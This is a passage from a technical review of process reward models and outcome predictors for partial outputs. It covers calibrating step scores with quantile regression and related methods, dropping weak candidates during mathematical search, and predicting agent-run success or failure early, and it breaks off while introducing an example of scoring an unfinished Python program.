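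| PQM | the value of each prefix | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| CRM | how each prefix relates to the final outcome | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| PUM | gain | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

With the ordinary PRM, accuracy nearly halved as the search widened. A wider search has more chances to find a prefix that the scorer overrates and keep it in place of better ones. PUM had the highest accuracy at every width, on both MATH500 and a set of Chinese exam problems, and with both policies tested.

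PUM and PQM learned from the same pool of prefixes, so Zhou and colleagues use this pair to isolate the effect of learning gain instead of value. But the subtraction that defines gain cannot explain PUM's lead. Both prefixes in a training pair belong to the same problem, so each student's baseline is the same for both and cancels:

(V(A) − V(no prefix)) − (V(B) − V(no prefix)) = V(A) − V(B).

Apart from the rescaling, PUM therefore learns to rank prefixes by their average success probability across six students. Its lead more likely comes from using several students, training directly on pairs, or discarding unclear pairs than from the subtraction, which would matter only for comparing prefixes of different problems.

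The choice of students also affects which policies the scorer works best for. The team trained one version that gave weak students 60% of the weight and strong ones 10%, and another with those weights reversed. The version that favored weak students was better at choosing among answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while the one that favored strong students was better for the stronger Qwen2.5-32B.

The measured gains also suggest a limit on how early any scorer can be useful. Average gain rose steadily with prefix length in solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended wrongly it stayed close to zero at first and fell sharply only later. The early steps of a wrong solution often do little measurable harm, so wrong solutions are hardest to recognise when dropping them would save the most computation.

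### How far the scores exceed success rates

Park and colleagues tested whether a PRM's scores match actual success rates. They used six policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including two trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from MATH500 and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder set of 60. Each policy wrote solutions and then completed every prefix of them eight times. The team treated the share of correct answers as the prefix's true success probability and compared it with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

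The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each policy, before and after a repair described below. "Solved" is the share of problems that the policy solves in a single attempt.

| Policy | MATH500: solved | ECE | ECE after repair | AIME: solved | ECE | ECE after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
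| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Overestimation accounted for 71% to 92% of the total squared error on MATH500, depending on the policy, and for more than 96% on AIME.

Harder problems are one cause of overconfidence. The expected calibration error was higher on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six policies, and more than three times as high for three of them. A solution to a hard problem can be correct for many steps and still fail, and a scorer that mainly detects errors will give those steps high scores.

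Weaker policies also tend to produce larger errors. On MATH500, the two Llama models had the lowest success rates and the highest ECEs. The scorer's input does not include the policy, so it cannot lower its score for a weak one. Qiao and colleagues isolated this effect by training a PRM on problems that combine images and text. Its errors on familiar kinds of problem centred on zero when the success rates came from the same source as the training labels, but when a 2-billion-parameter model supplied the rollouts, its scores were too high on average, even on these problems.

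On AIME, however, the weakest policy had the lowest ECE and the strongest had the highest. Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeds there, so its ECE of 0.24 is roughly the average score that the PRM gave its prefixes. For R1-Qwen-7B, which succeeds more often, the average score must have been above 0.5. The PRM probably scored the weaker model lower because that model makes obvious mistakes, while the stronger one writes plausible steps that still do not lead to the answer.

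These results treat the score as a probability of success, but Qwen's PRM was trained on labels that mark whether a step contains an error. It should therefore give a correct step a high score even when the model writing the solution has almost no chance of solving the problem. The score is still overconfident as a forecast of success, and more training on the same labels would not fix that.

### Turning a score into a number of samples

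Forecasts matter when a system has to decide how many solutions to generate. The sample formula introduced earlier, N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), follows from the fact that N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which must be no more than 1 − C. For C = 0.99, it gives:

| Success probability p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | 1 | 2 | 7 | 21 | 90 |

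A scorer that predicts 0.50 when the true probability is 0.05 therefore cuts the samples from 90 to 7, which leaves only a 30% chance that any of them is right. The formula also assumes that the system can recognise a right answer. In practice a PRM has to pick it out, so accuracy is lower than C.

Park and colleagues used the formula to choose how many solutions to generate for each problem, up to a limit of 64. The PRM scored each problem before the policy had written anything, and its original scores were so high that the average number of samples fell from 64 to 1.04 on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. An empty solution contains no errors, so a score close to 1 is defensible as a measure of correctness, but it is useless for predicting whether the policy will solve the problem. The number of samples was also the same for all six policies, because the PRM saw the same input each time.

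| MATH500 accuracy | One sample | 64 samples | Number set by original scores | Number set by repaired scores | Average samples after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 22 |
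| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

With the original scores, all six policies lost almost all the benefit of sampling more than once. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most, falling from 47.6% to 22.8%.

### Repairing the scores with quantile regression

A calibrated average would not be enough to set the number of samples. Suppose the scorer cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of prefix, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The best average prediction is 0.5, and the formula gives 7 samples. That is more than the easy prefixes need, but it gives the hard ones only a 52% chance of at least one success. A cautious prediction of 0.1 gives 44 samples, enough for both.

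Park and colleagues therefore trained the PRM to predict quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is a value that the true probability falls below in only one case in ten. For a predicted quantile r at level β and an observed success rate s, the loss is

β · max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − s).

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high, but only 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. Minimizing the loss therefore lowers the prediction until about a tenth of the observed rates lie below it.

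The training data came from 500 problems in the MATH training set. For each problem, the policy wrote eight solutions and completed every prefix of each solution eight times. The team then adjusted a small part of the PRM and gave it outputs for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. They used the 50% quantile to measure calibration and the 10% quantile to set the number of samples, but still used the original scores to choose the final answer.

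This procedure adapts the PRM to one policy at a time, which addresses its lack of information about which policy will continue the prefix. But it takes a lot of compute. At 20 steps per solution, which the paper describes as typical, each policy needs about 640,000 completions.

After the repair, ECE fell for every policy on both sets of problems. On MATH500, accuracy stayed within 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of the accuracy with 64 samples, while the average number of samples fell to between 15 and 41. The system used about four times as many samples on the hardest MATH500 problems as on the easiest.

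Simpler corrections worked less well than quantile regression. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Isotonic regression and histogram binning replace each score with the success rate observed for similar scores. All three often helped with weak policies on MATH500, where almost every score was too high. But they apply the same correction to every prefix with the same score, so a correction learned from MATH problems usually failed on AIME. Quantile regression can also use the problem's content and the step's position.

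The team proves that, with unlimited samples and perfect selection, the chance of success is at least C × (1 − the quantile's true error rate). With C = 0.99 and an error rate of exactly 10%, this lower bound is about 89%. The proof assumes that test problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems, so it does not cover the move from MATH to AIME.

The repair corrected a serious overestimate on AIME, but the low ECEs there are no evidence that the PRM can tell the rare successes from the failures. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of those problems in one attempt, so a scorer that always predicted zero would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the repaired PRM. A variant of ECE that gives each bin equal weight, however few prefixes it contains, was still 0.13. The repair also saved little computation on AIME, because the cautious estimates led to the use of 91% to 100%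 of the 64 samples.

The formula can also be used partway through a solution. The team used the lowest cautious estimate to decide how many next steps to try in a beam search that kept eight prefixes and normally tried eight steps for each. On MATH500, this needed between 37% and 99% of the usual generations. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points for four policies, but rose by 4.6 points for R1-Qwen-7B and 15.2 for R1-Llama-8B. Generating fewer candidates should not improve a search with a perfect scorer, so the wider search may have been selecting steps whose scores were too high. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

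A well-calibrated PRM can still be bad at choosing answers. Park and colleagues also tested ReasonEval-7B, a PRM whose original scores were already fairly well calibrated. When it chose among 64 answers from R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8%, below the 75.6% from taking one at random. Qwen's PRM, whose original scores were less well calibrated, reached 86.4% on the same task.

### Newer ways to represent uncertainty

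Quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantiles before training, and the model predicts each one separately, so it can produce a 10% quantile that is higher than its 50% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by learning the whole curve of quantiles at once. Two other methods from 2026, BetaPRM and BayesianPRM, change how the PRM itself learns.

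| Method | What it adds | Problems | Main measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional optimal transport (Ma and colleagues) | every quantile, always in the right order | mathematics in text, six policies | average ECE from 0.28 to 0.09 on MATH500 and from 0.66 to 0.32 on AIME |
| BetaPRM (Li and colleagues) | an estimate of how reliable each score is | mathematics with images | best-of-16 accuracy up by 1.3 to 3.4 points |
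| BayesianPRM (Qiao and colleagues) | several scorers, weighted by reliability and caution | reasoning with images | average ECE from 0.26 to 0.19; best-of-16 accuracy up by 1.5 points |

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, the best way preserves their order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution maps to the lowest tenth of the other. Ma and colleagues train a neural network to map PRM scores to success rates in this way, using the PRM's internal activations as context. The network's structure keeps the map increasing, so its estimate for a higher quantile cannot fall below its estimate for a lower one.

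With the full curve, the system can also choose the number of samples another way. It averages the chance of at least one success over all the plausible values of p, and samples until this average reaches C. In the earlier example, where p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, this gives 38 samples, compared with 7 from the average prediction and 44 from the cautious one.

In these tests, optimal transport had a lower average ECE than quantile regression (0.09 against 0.16 on MATH500, and 0.32 against 0.48 on AIME). But the comparison has weaknesses. The team used its own version of quantile regression, which trained only one layer on top of the PRM, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted layers inside it. The MATH500 figures include problems used for training. The team also used the mean of the predicted distribution for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression, and ECE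 favours the mean when the distribution is lopsided because it compares average predictions with average success rates.

The two studies report different errors before calibration, although they use the same PRM and policies. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report 0.57 and Park and colleagues report 0.24. Their results therefore do not show which calibration method is better. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot fix a PRM that ranks poorly. With ReasonEval-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, it worsened the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.22.

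BetaPRM is the PRM from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, described earlier, that predicts a distribution over V. Li and colleagues represent this distribution by a mean μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is confident. The standard deviation is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

For a score of 0.8, raising the concentration from 4 to 99 lowers the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.04. When choosing among finished solutions, the team averages the step scores and subtracts a penalty for steps with a high standard deviation. The accuracy gains therefore come from both the new training and the new selection rule.

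The concentration seems to contain information that the score alone lacks. Li and colleagues used it to decide when to stop generating solutions and which uncertain steps to retry, which took 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating 16 solutions. When they replaced the learned uncertainty with a simple function of an ordinary PRM's score, accuracy fell on every benchmark and token use rose in all but one case.

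But knowing that a score is unreliable does not correct its average. Qiao and colleagues, who trained BetaPRM, measured an average ECE of 0.286 for it and 0.257 for an ordinary PRM. BetaPRM's error was higher possibly because it models the noise in its training labels, while the test success rates came from a different policy. BetaPRM still chose slightly better answers, with a best-of-16 accuracy of 55.7% against 55.0%.

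BayesianPRM is designed to address both problems. Qiao and colleagues attach 20 small scoring layers to one language model, with random differences so that they do not all learn the same function. A separate network learns how much weight to give each scorer for a given prefix. The final step multiplies each weight by exp(−score/0.05), which favours low scores. If two scorers starting with equal weights give 0.8 and 0.6, the higher score gets only 2% of the final weight, and the combined score is about 0.60.

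This caution takes effect only when the scorers disagree. If all 20 give a prefix 0.9, the result is still 0.9, even if the policy in use would almost always fail from there. BayesianPRM reduces overestimation on average, but its input still does not identify the policy.

In a further experiment, Qiao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and relabelled it with rollouts from the policy used in the test. Training the network that weights the scorers on these new labels lowered average ECE from 0.186 to 0.126, but raised best-of-16 accuracy only from 56.5% to 56.8%. Quantile regression with the same relabelled data reached an average ECE of 0.187.

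## Dropping reasoning and agent runs before they finish

Scores for unfinished outputs save the most computation when a system uses them to drop weak candidates early, but the system may also drop a candidate that would have succeeded. In mathematics, dropping candidates based on step scores helps small searches but can make large ones perform worse than plain repeated sampling. In the best tests on agents, trained predictors ended between a third and a half of runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 84% to 95% of those runs. However, these predictors relied on earlier runs of the same tasks.

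### The cost of a wrong drop

A mistake in ranking finished solutions is often reversible. If a scorer ranks the only correct solution third out of eight, a second scorer or a person may still pick it. But if the scorer drops a run that would have succeeded, there is no finished solution to pick, so the harm depends on how many good candidates remain.

Suppose a search drops half of its prefixes each round, and the scorer keeps each good prefix with probability 0.8. If the scorer's errors are independent, a search with g good prefixes loses all of them in one round with probability 0.2^g.

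| Good prefixes in each round | Chance of losing all of them in one round | Chance that a good one survives all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 92% |

The scorer is equally accurate in all three rows, but it does much more harm on hard problems because they tend to have few good prefixes. In practice, its errors are also correlated, because prefixes that use the same method tend to get similar scores. Having several good prefixes therefore protects less than the table suggests.

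Keeping a bad candidate costs only the computation needed to finish it. Let c be that cost, v the value of a right answer, and q the chance that the other candidates produce one anyway. If candidates succeed independently, dropping one with success probability V is worthwhile only when

V × (1 − q) × v < c.

If a right answer is worth 100 times the compute needed to finish a candidate, the system should drop a lone candidate only when its chance of success, V, is below 0.01. If there are other candidates that together have a 95% chance of success, the threshold rises to 0.20. This rule requires accurate probabilities, which step scorers in mathematics rarely give without correction.

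### Scoring a step before it ends

Beam search with a process reward model (PRM) normally scores each candidate only after it finishes its current step. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues instead scored each step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025). Their method drops the lowest-scoring candidates, lets the others finish the step, and branches each survivor into several new candidates. They hypothesise that PRMs are also "partial reward models", whose scores for part of a step predict their scores for the whole step.

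The correlation between the partial and full scores was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. When the team cut each step at half its length, the partial score explained 63% of the variance in the full score with one PRM (a correlation of 0.79) and 72% with another (0.85). But the partial and full scores come from the same PRM, and neither shows whether the solution reached the right answer.

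Some of the correlation comes from overlap, as it does with chat replies. Cheshmi and colleagues calculate that if tokens contribute independently, overlap alone gives a correlation of √(τ/L) after τ tokens of an L-token step. That is 0.71 for half a step, somewhat lower than the PRMs' correlation. A correlation of 0.78 would require about 61% of the step, so if the formula holds for these PRMs, 32 tokens is already more than half of a typical step.

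The team also proves a limit on the risk of dropping the best of N candidates:

P(drop the best) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest expected gap between the best candidate's partial score and any other's, and σ measures the noise. With 64 candidates, guaranteeing a risk below 1% takes a gap of about six times the noise. The best and second-best of 64 candidates will seldom be that far apart, so the guarantee is weak in practice. "Best" here also means the highest final score from the PRM, which may belong to a wrong solution.

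The results on MATH500 are therefore more informative. The table gives accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The figures in brackets give the computation used as a share of the ordinary search's.

| Policy | Candidates | Score after whole step | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 48.0% | 40.3% (37%) | 43.2% (32%) | 46.8% (12%) |
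| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% (94%) | 51.2% (91%) | 51.3% (69%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 53.3% | 49.6% (22%) | 54.2% (20%) | 59.4% (16%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% (66%) | 59.3% (49%) | 66.1% (36%) |

Cheshmi and colleagues summarise their results with this PRM as a 1.4- to 9-fold saving in computation with no loss of accuracy. That is fair for Qwen when candidates are dropped after 64 or 128 tokens, but Llama lost up to 4.8 points of accuracy at those lengths. Both policies lost between 3 and 8 points when candidates were dropped after 32 tokens. Llama's losses were larger with 8 candidates than with 64, which would make sense if a wider search has more good candidates to spare.

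Waiting longer before dropping candidates also reduced total computation. The team attributes this to later decisions keeping fewer weak candidates, which tend to run long. But on SAT-MATH, a set of school-level problems, Llama with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM did worse at every search width when it dropped candidates after 128 tokens rather than 64.

Qwen's gains are surprising because the method chooses candidates with less information than the ordinary search uses. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection makes room for new lines of reasoning. Alternatively, the PRM's scores for whole steps may have been misleading, and judging candidates by partial steps happened to avoid some of its errors.

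### When repeated sampling overtakes search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared search with generating many complete solutions independently, using two 7-billion-parameter policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. Yu, Li and Wang measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. One scorer estimated success probability, and the other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

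When each method produced only one finished solution, search was clearly better. With the PRM, search led by more than 20 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. But coverage grew faster with repeated sampling, which was ahead in that test by the time each method had produced 16 solutions. On MATH500, with the scorer that estimated success probability, repeated sampling overtook search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

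The search did worse than independent sampling even though it used roughly eight times as many tokens to produce 32 finished solutions. It used more because it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

The next table gives the results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Each figure is the search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

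| MATH problems | Success-probability scorer: 1 solution | 32 solutions | PRM: 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that a search with 64 candidates and 8 surviving paths failed to solve. They completed each candidate 4 or 16 times, depending on the problem set, and called it valid if any completion was right. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search generated valid candidates at every step but at some point dropped all of them. In the rest, it generated no valid candidate in at least one step. Wrong drops were most common where valid candidates were scarce, which fits the arithmetic above.

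Like the hard labels described earlier, this definition counts a prefix as valid even if it rarely succeeds, so the figures probably overstate how often the scorer made a bad choice.

Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they drew candidates at random instead of always keeping the top ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T). If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature T of 10 makes the best candidate at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst, so the draw is almost uniform. Random selection raised the share of selection rounds that kept a valid candidate by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on difficulty levels missing from the training data. One likely reason is that the top-scoring candidates resemble one another and fail together, while a random draw is more varied. The team measured this only within selection rounds, so its effect on final accuracy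 is unknown.

Coverage also favours varied solutions, and it is the right measure when a program can check every answer, as with formal proofs. But a system that must submit one answer has to choose among its 32 solutions and may pick a wrong one. A better scorer may also help, as the Prefix Utility Model did in wide beam searches. Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or more training data, either of which might delay the point at which search falls behind.

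### Stopping agent runs

Agent runs take a lot of compute because each step needs at least one model call and a run can last dozens of steps. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces a predictor called Precog-RM that reads the actions an agent has taken and the responses it has received. A fixed text encoder converts each action and response into a vector, and a small neural network combines these into a single vector for the whole run.

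To predict the outcome of a new run, Precog-RM needs finished runs of the same task. It averages the vectors of the successful ones and of the failed ones, and compares the new run's distance to each average:

p(success) = exp(−d_success) / (exp(−d_success) + exp(−d_failure)).

A prediction of 0.9 requires the failure average to be about 2.2 units further away than the success average. The system stops a run when p rises above a threshold θ or falls below 1 − θ.

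Gill and colleagues tested this on Tau2-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, and BFCLv3, where agents call software functions over several turns. The researchers used only tasks on which the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so Precog-RM could not do well just by telling easy tasks from hard ones.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped early | Accuracy on stopped runs | Steps saved |
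|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.9 | 45% | 0.84 | 20% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.9 | 37% | 0.90 | 16% |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.8 | 69% | 0.74 | about 40% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.8 | 56% | 0.77 | about 32% |

If the predictions were calibrated, at least 90% of the runs stopped at a threshold of 0.9 would have the predicted outcome, as would at least 80% of those stopped at 0.8. Three of the four accuracies are below these levels, so Precog-RM is overconfident, though much less so than the mathematics PRMs. Lowering the threshold on Tau2-Bench raises the share of all runs that get a wrong outcome from about 7% to 18%.

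Gating failed on AgentClinic, where an agent playing a doctor questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. Accuracy on the stopped runs was close to chance at every threshold. Gill and colleagues note that Precog-RM was appropriately conservative there, but it still stopped 25% of runs at a threshold of 0.8, a high share given its near-chance accuracy.

Their explanation is that the agent can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so its visible actions are weak evidence of the outcome. When they stopped the agent from ordering tests, they found no confirmed drop in success in 62% to 83% of scenarios, depending on the model. But they had already removed those scenarios from the evaluation. The explanation may still apply to the training data, which still included them, but it does not fully account for the poor results on the remaining scenarios.

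Precog-RM also transferred much better to new agents than to new kinds of task. When trained on runs from two models and tested on a third, it ranked successes above failures in about 84% of pairs on average, compared with about 86% when its training data included the tested model. On a benchmark that wasn't in its training data, it did no better than the same network with random weights.

The team also used early stopping while training an agent based on Qwen3-8B. The training method compares the rewards of several runs of the same task, and a stopped run received its predicted outcome as its reward. Training without early stopping raised the success rate on test tasks from 20.8% to 35.0%. With early stopping, the most cautious setting saved 10% of the computation and reached 35.6%. A more aggressive setting saved 47% and reached 31.9%, and the most aggressive saved 63% and reached 28.3%.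 Results for these settings varied by 2 to 4 points between training runs, so the lower success rate at the 47% saving may be partly due to chance.

### Separate predictors for success and failure

Precog-RM uses one probability to stop both runs that are likely to succeed and runs that are likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two models, one to predict success and one to predict failure. To make benchmarks cheaper, it stops a run once the outcome is clear and records the prediction. The models are ensembles of decision trees that use several hundred features, such as how often the agent has repeated an action, which errors have appeared and whether tests have passed.

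The team tested only on agents missing from the training data. For each benchmark, they chose a threshold that kept the average error in an agent's measured success rate to about 2 points. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, appears twice in the table because the team ran two tests on it. One excluded training runs that used the same language model as the tested agent, and the other excluded those that used the same scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools.

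| Benchmark | Threshold | Success predictor: runs stopped | Correct | Failure predictor: runs stopped | Correct | Steps saved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.95 | 20.4% | 93.9% | 14.4% | 96.7% | 26.0% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 1.6% | 82.7% | 19.3% | 89.4% | 25.4% |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 6.2% | 69.0% | 11.2% | 91.8% | 17.7% |
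| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 0% | – | 27.6% | 96.6% | 23.0% |

The failure predictor worked on all three benchmarks, but the success predictor was reliable only on SWE-bench Verified. Only that benchmark supplies reference solutions, which the models can compare with the agent's work, but these probably don't explain the difference. Removing all the reference features lowered overall accuracy on SWE-bench only from 95.0% to 93.9%. Failure may be easier to see because retrying the same edit against the same error is a clear warning sign, while an agent that is doing well can still make a mistake at the end.

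When the predictors are separate, a developer can switch off the unreliable one. Shi and colleagues did this when ranking agents on TerminalBench and Toolathlon, and their rankings closely matched those from full runs (rank correlations of 0.959 to 0.994).

In benchmarking, some errors cancel out. On SWE-bench Verified, wrong predictions of success add about 1.2 points to the average success rate, and wrong predictions of failure subtract about 0.5. The net increase of about 0.7 points is close to the 0.8 points that Shi and colleagues measured. These errors don't cancel out in a search, because stopping a bad run by mistaking it for a success does not make up for dropping a good one.

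### "Will fail" and "will fail soon"

A warning system can predict that a run will fail eventually or that it will fail within the next few steps. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of their monitor for different horizons. For a horizon of H steps, a prefix gets the label 1 if the run fails and has at most H steps left, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a run makes a fatal mistake at step 5 and fails at step 20. Neither a short horizon nor an unlimited one produces labels that show where the mistake happened. With H = 3, only steps 17 to 20 get a label of 1, so step 6 counts as safe even though the run can no longer succeed. With no limit on the horizon, all 20 steps get a label of 1, including those before the mistake.

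The unlimited version estimates 1 − V, the probability of eventual failure. The short version estimates

P(fails within H steps) = P(fails) × P(has at most H steps left, given that it fails).

If a run has a 90% chance of failing, and a 5% chance of ending within three steps if it does fail, its score for "will fail within three steps" should be 0.045. A low score of this kind therefore doesn't justify continuing the run. Predicting whether a run will fail at all is better for saving computation, because a warning three steps before the end leaves little to save.

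Huang's team set each alarm threshold to give false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. The actual rates for the horizons below ranged from 7% to 12%. "Run left" is the average share of a failed run that remained when the first alarm went off, counting missed failures as zero. WebArena tests agents on websites, and SkillsBench covers a wide range of tasks.

| Benchmark | Failures caught, H = 3 | Run left | Failures caught, no limit | Run left |
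|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| Tau2-Bench | nearly 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The unlimited monitor warned much earlier on every benchmark but missed more failures on three of them. Huang and colleagues tested warnings, not automatic stopping, but their figures can be used to estimate what share of runs stopped at the first alarm would have succeeded. This share can differ greatly between benchmarks with similar false-alarm rates, because it also depends on how many runs succeed overall. It would be about one in five on Tau2-Bench, where 66% of the test runs succeed, and about one in 26 on WebArena, where only 22% do.

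The team also compared the trained monitor with a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they prompted to score a sample of the same prefixes for H = 3. They measured average precision, which is high when prefixes close to failure rank above the rest. A random scorer's average precision is roughly the share of prefixes labeled 1.

| Benchmark | Share of prefixes labelled 1 | Trained monitor | Prompted judge |
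|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.836 | 0.450 |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.087 | 0.699 | 0.396 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.556 | 0.107 |

The judge was better than chance on WebArena and Tau2-Bench, only slightly better on TerminalBench, and no better on SkillsBench. It scored 200 prefixes. Even if that means 200 per benchmark, TerminalBench and SkillsBench would have only about 14 to 17 prefixes with a label of 1, so their figures are rough.

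The judge was also at a disadvantage because predicting failure within three steps requires knowing how long such runs usually last, which the monitor could learn from thousands of finished runs. Every test task also appeared in the monitor's training data, and Huang and colleagues did not test it on new agents. The comparison is good evidence for training a monitor when past runs of the same tasks are available, but it doesn't show that judges are bad at recognising when a run is going wrong.

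Shi and colleagues compared the decision trees with a judge they had trained on past runs. On SWE-bench, the judge stopped 18.7% of runs with 90.7% accuracy, while the trees stopped 34.8% with 95.0% accuracy. But the judge had only half a billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

### Judges choosing among partial answers

Judge models can also choose which partial answers to continue when a question has no single right answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended questions in science and medicine, each with its own list of marking criteria. At every stage, the policy wrote N continuations. A judge read the criteria and scored each partial answer from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good complete answer, and the search kept the B highest-scoring ones. A separate, larger model graded the final answers.

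| Policy and subject | One direct answer | Judge | N = 4, B = 1 | N = 8, B = 2 | N = 20, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
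| | | Qwen3-30B | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

The search beat a single direct answer in 17 of 24 comparisons, and larger searches always did better than smaller ones. But with Llama on science questions, it lost all six comparisons, even with 20 continuations at every stage. The largest gap was 14.6 points.

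This problem did not occur when the same two judges scored finished answers. When they picked the best of N complete answers, their choice beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with N = 4 and 17.2 points with N = 40. The judges had the marking criteria both here and in the search, which most deployed systems do not.

If a judge with N = 4 and B = 1 picked continuations at random, the search would amount to ordinary sampling and should score about 55. Llama's score of 40.5 suggests that the judge systematically picked openings that led to worse answers, perhaps because they met some criteria early and left little room to develop the rest. The way the search divides answers or decides when to stop could also have lowered the score. Running the search with random choices would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report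 such a test.

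## Scoring incomplete programs

Running a finished program against tests is a reliable way to find out whether it works. But an unfinished program usually cannot run, and it may call functions that are not defined yet. Developers of code scorers therefore make training labels by completing or altering programs and testing the results. Using these scorers to train code models or select among their outputs has improved results, usually by a few percentage points. However, there is almost no direct evidence of how accurately they score unfinished programs.

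### A program cut at line five

This Python program reads whole numbers and prints the sum of the primes among them.

```
 1  def main():
 2      numbers = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
 3      total = 0
 4      for n in numbers:
 5          if is_prime(n):
 6              total += n
 7      print(total)
 8  def is_prime(n):
 9      return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1))
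10  main()
```

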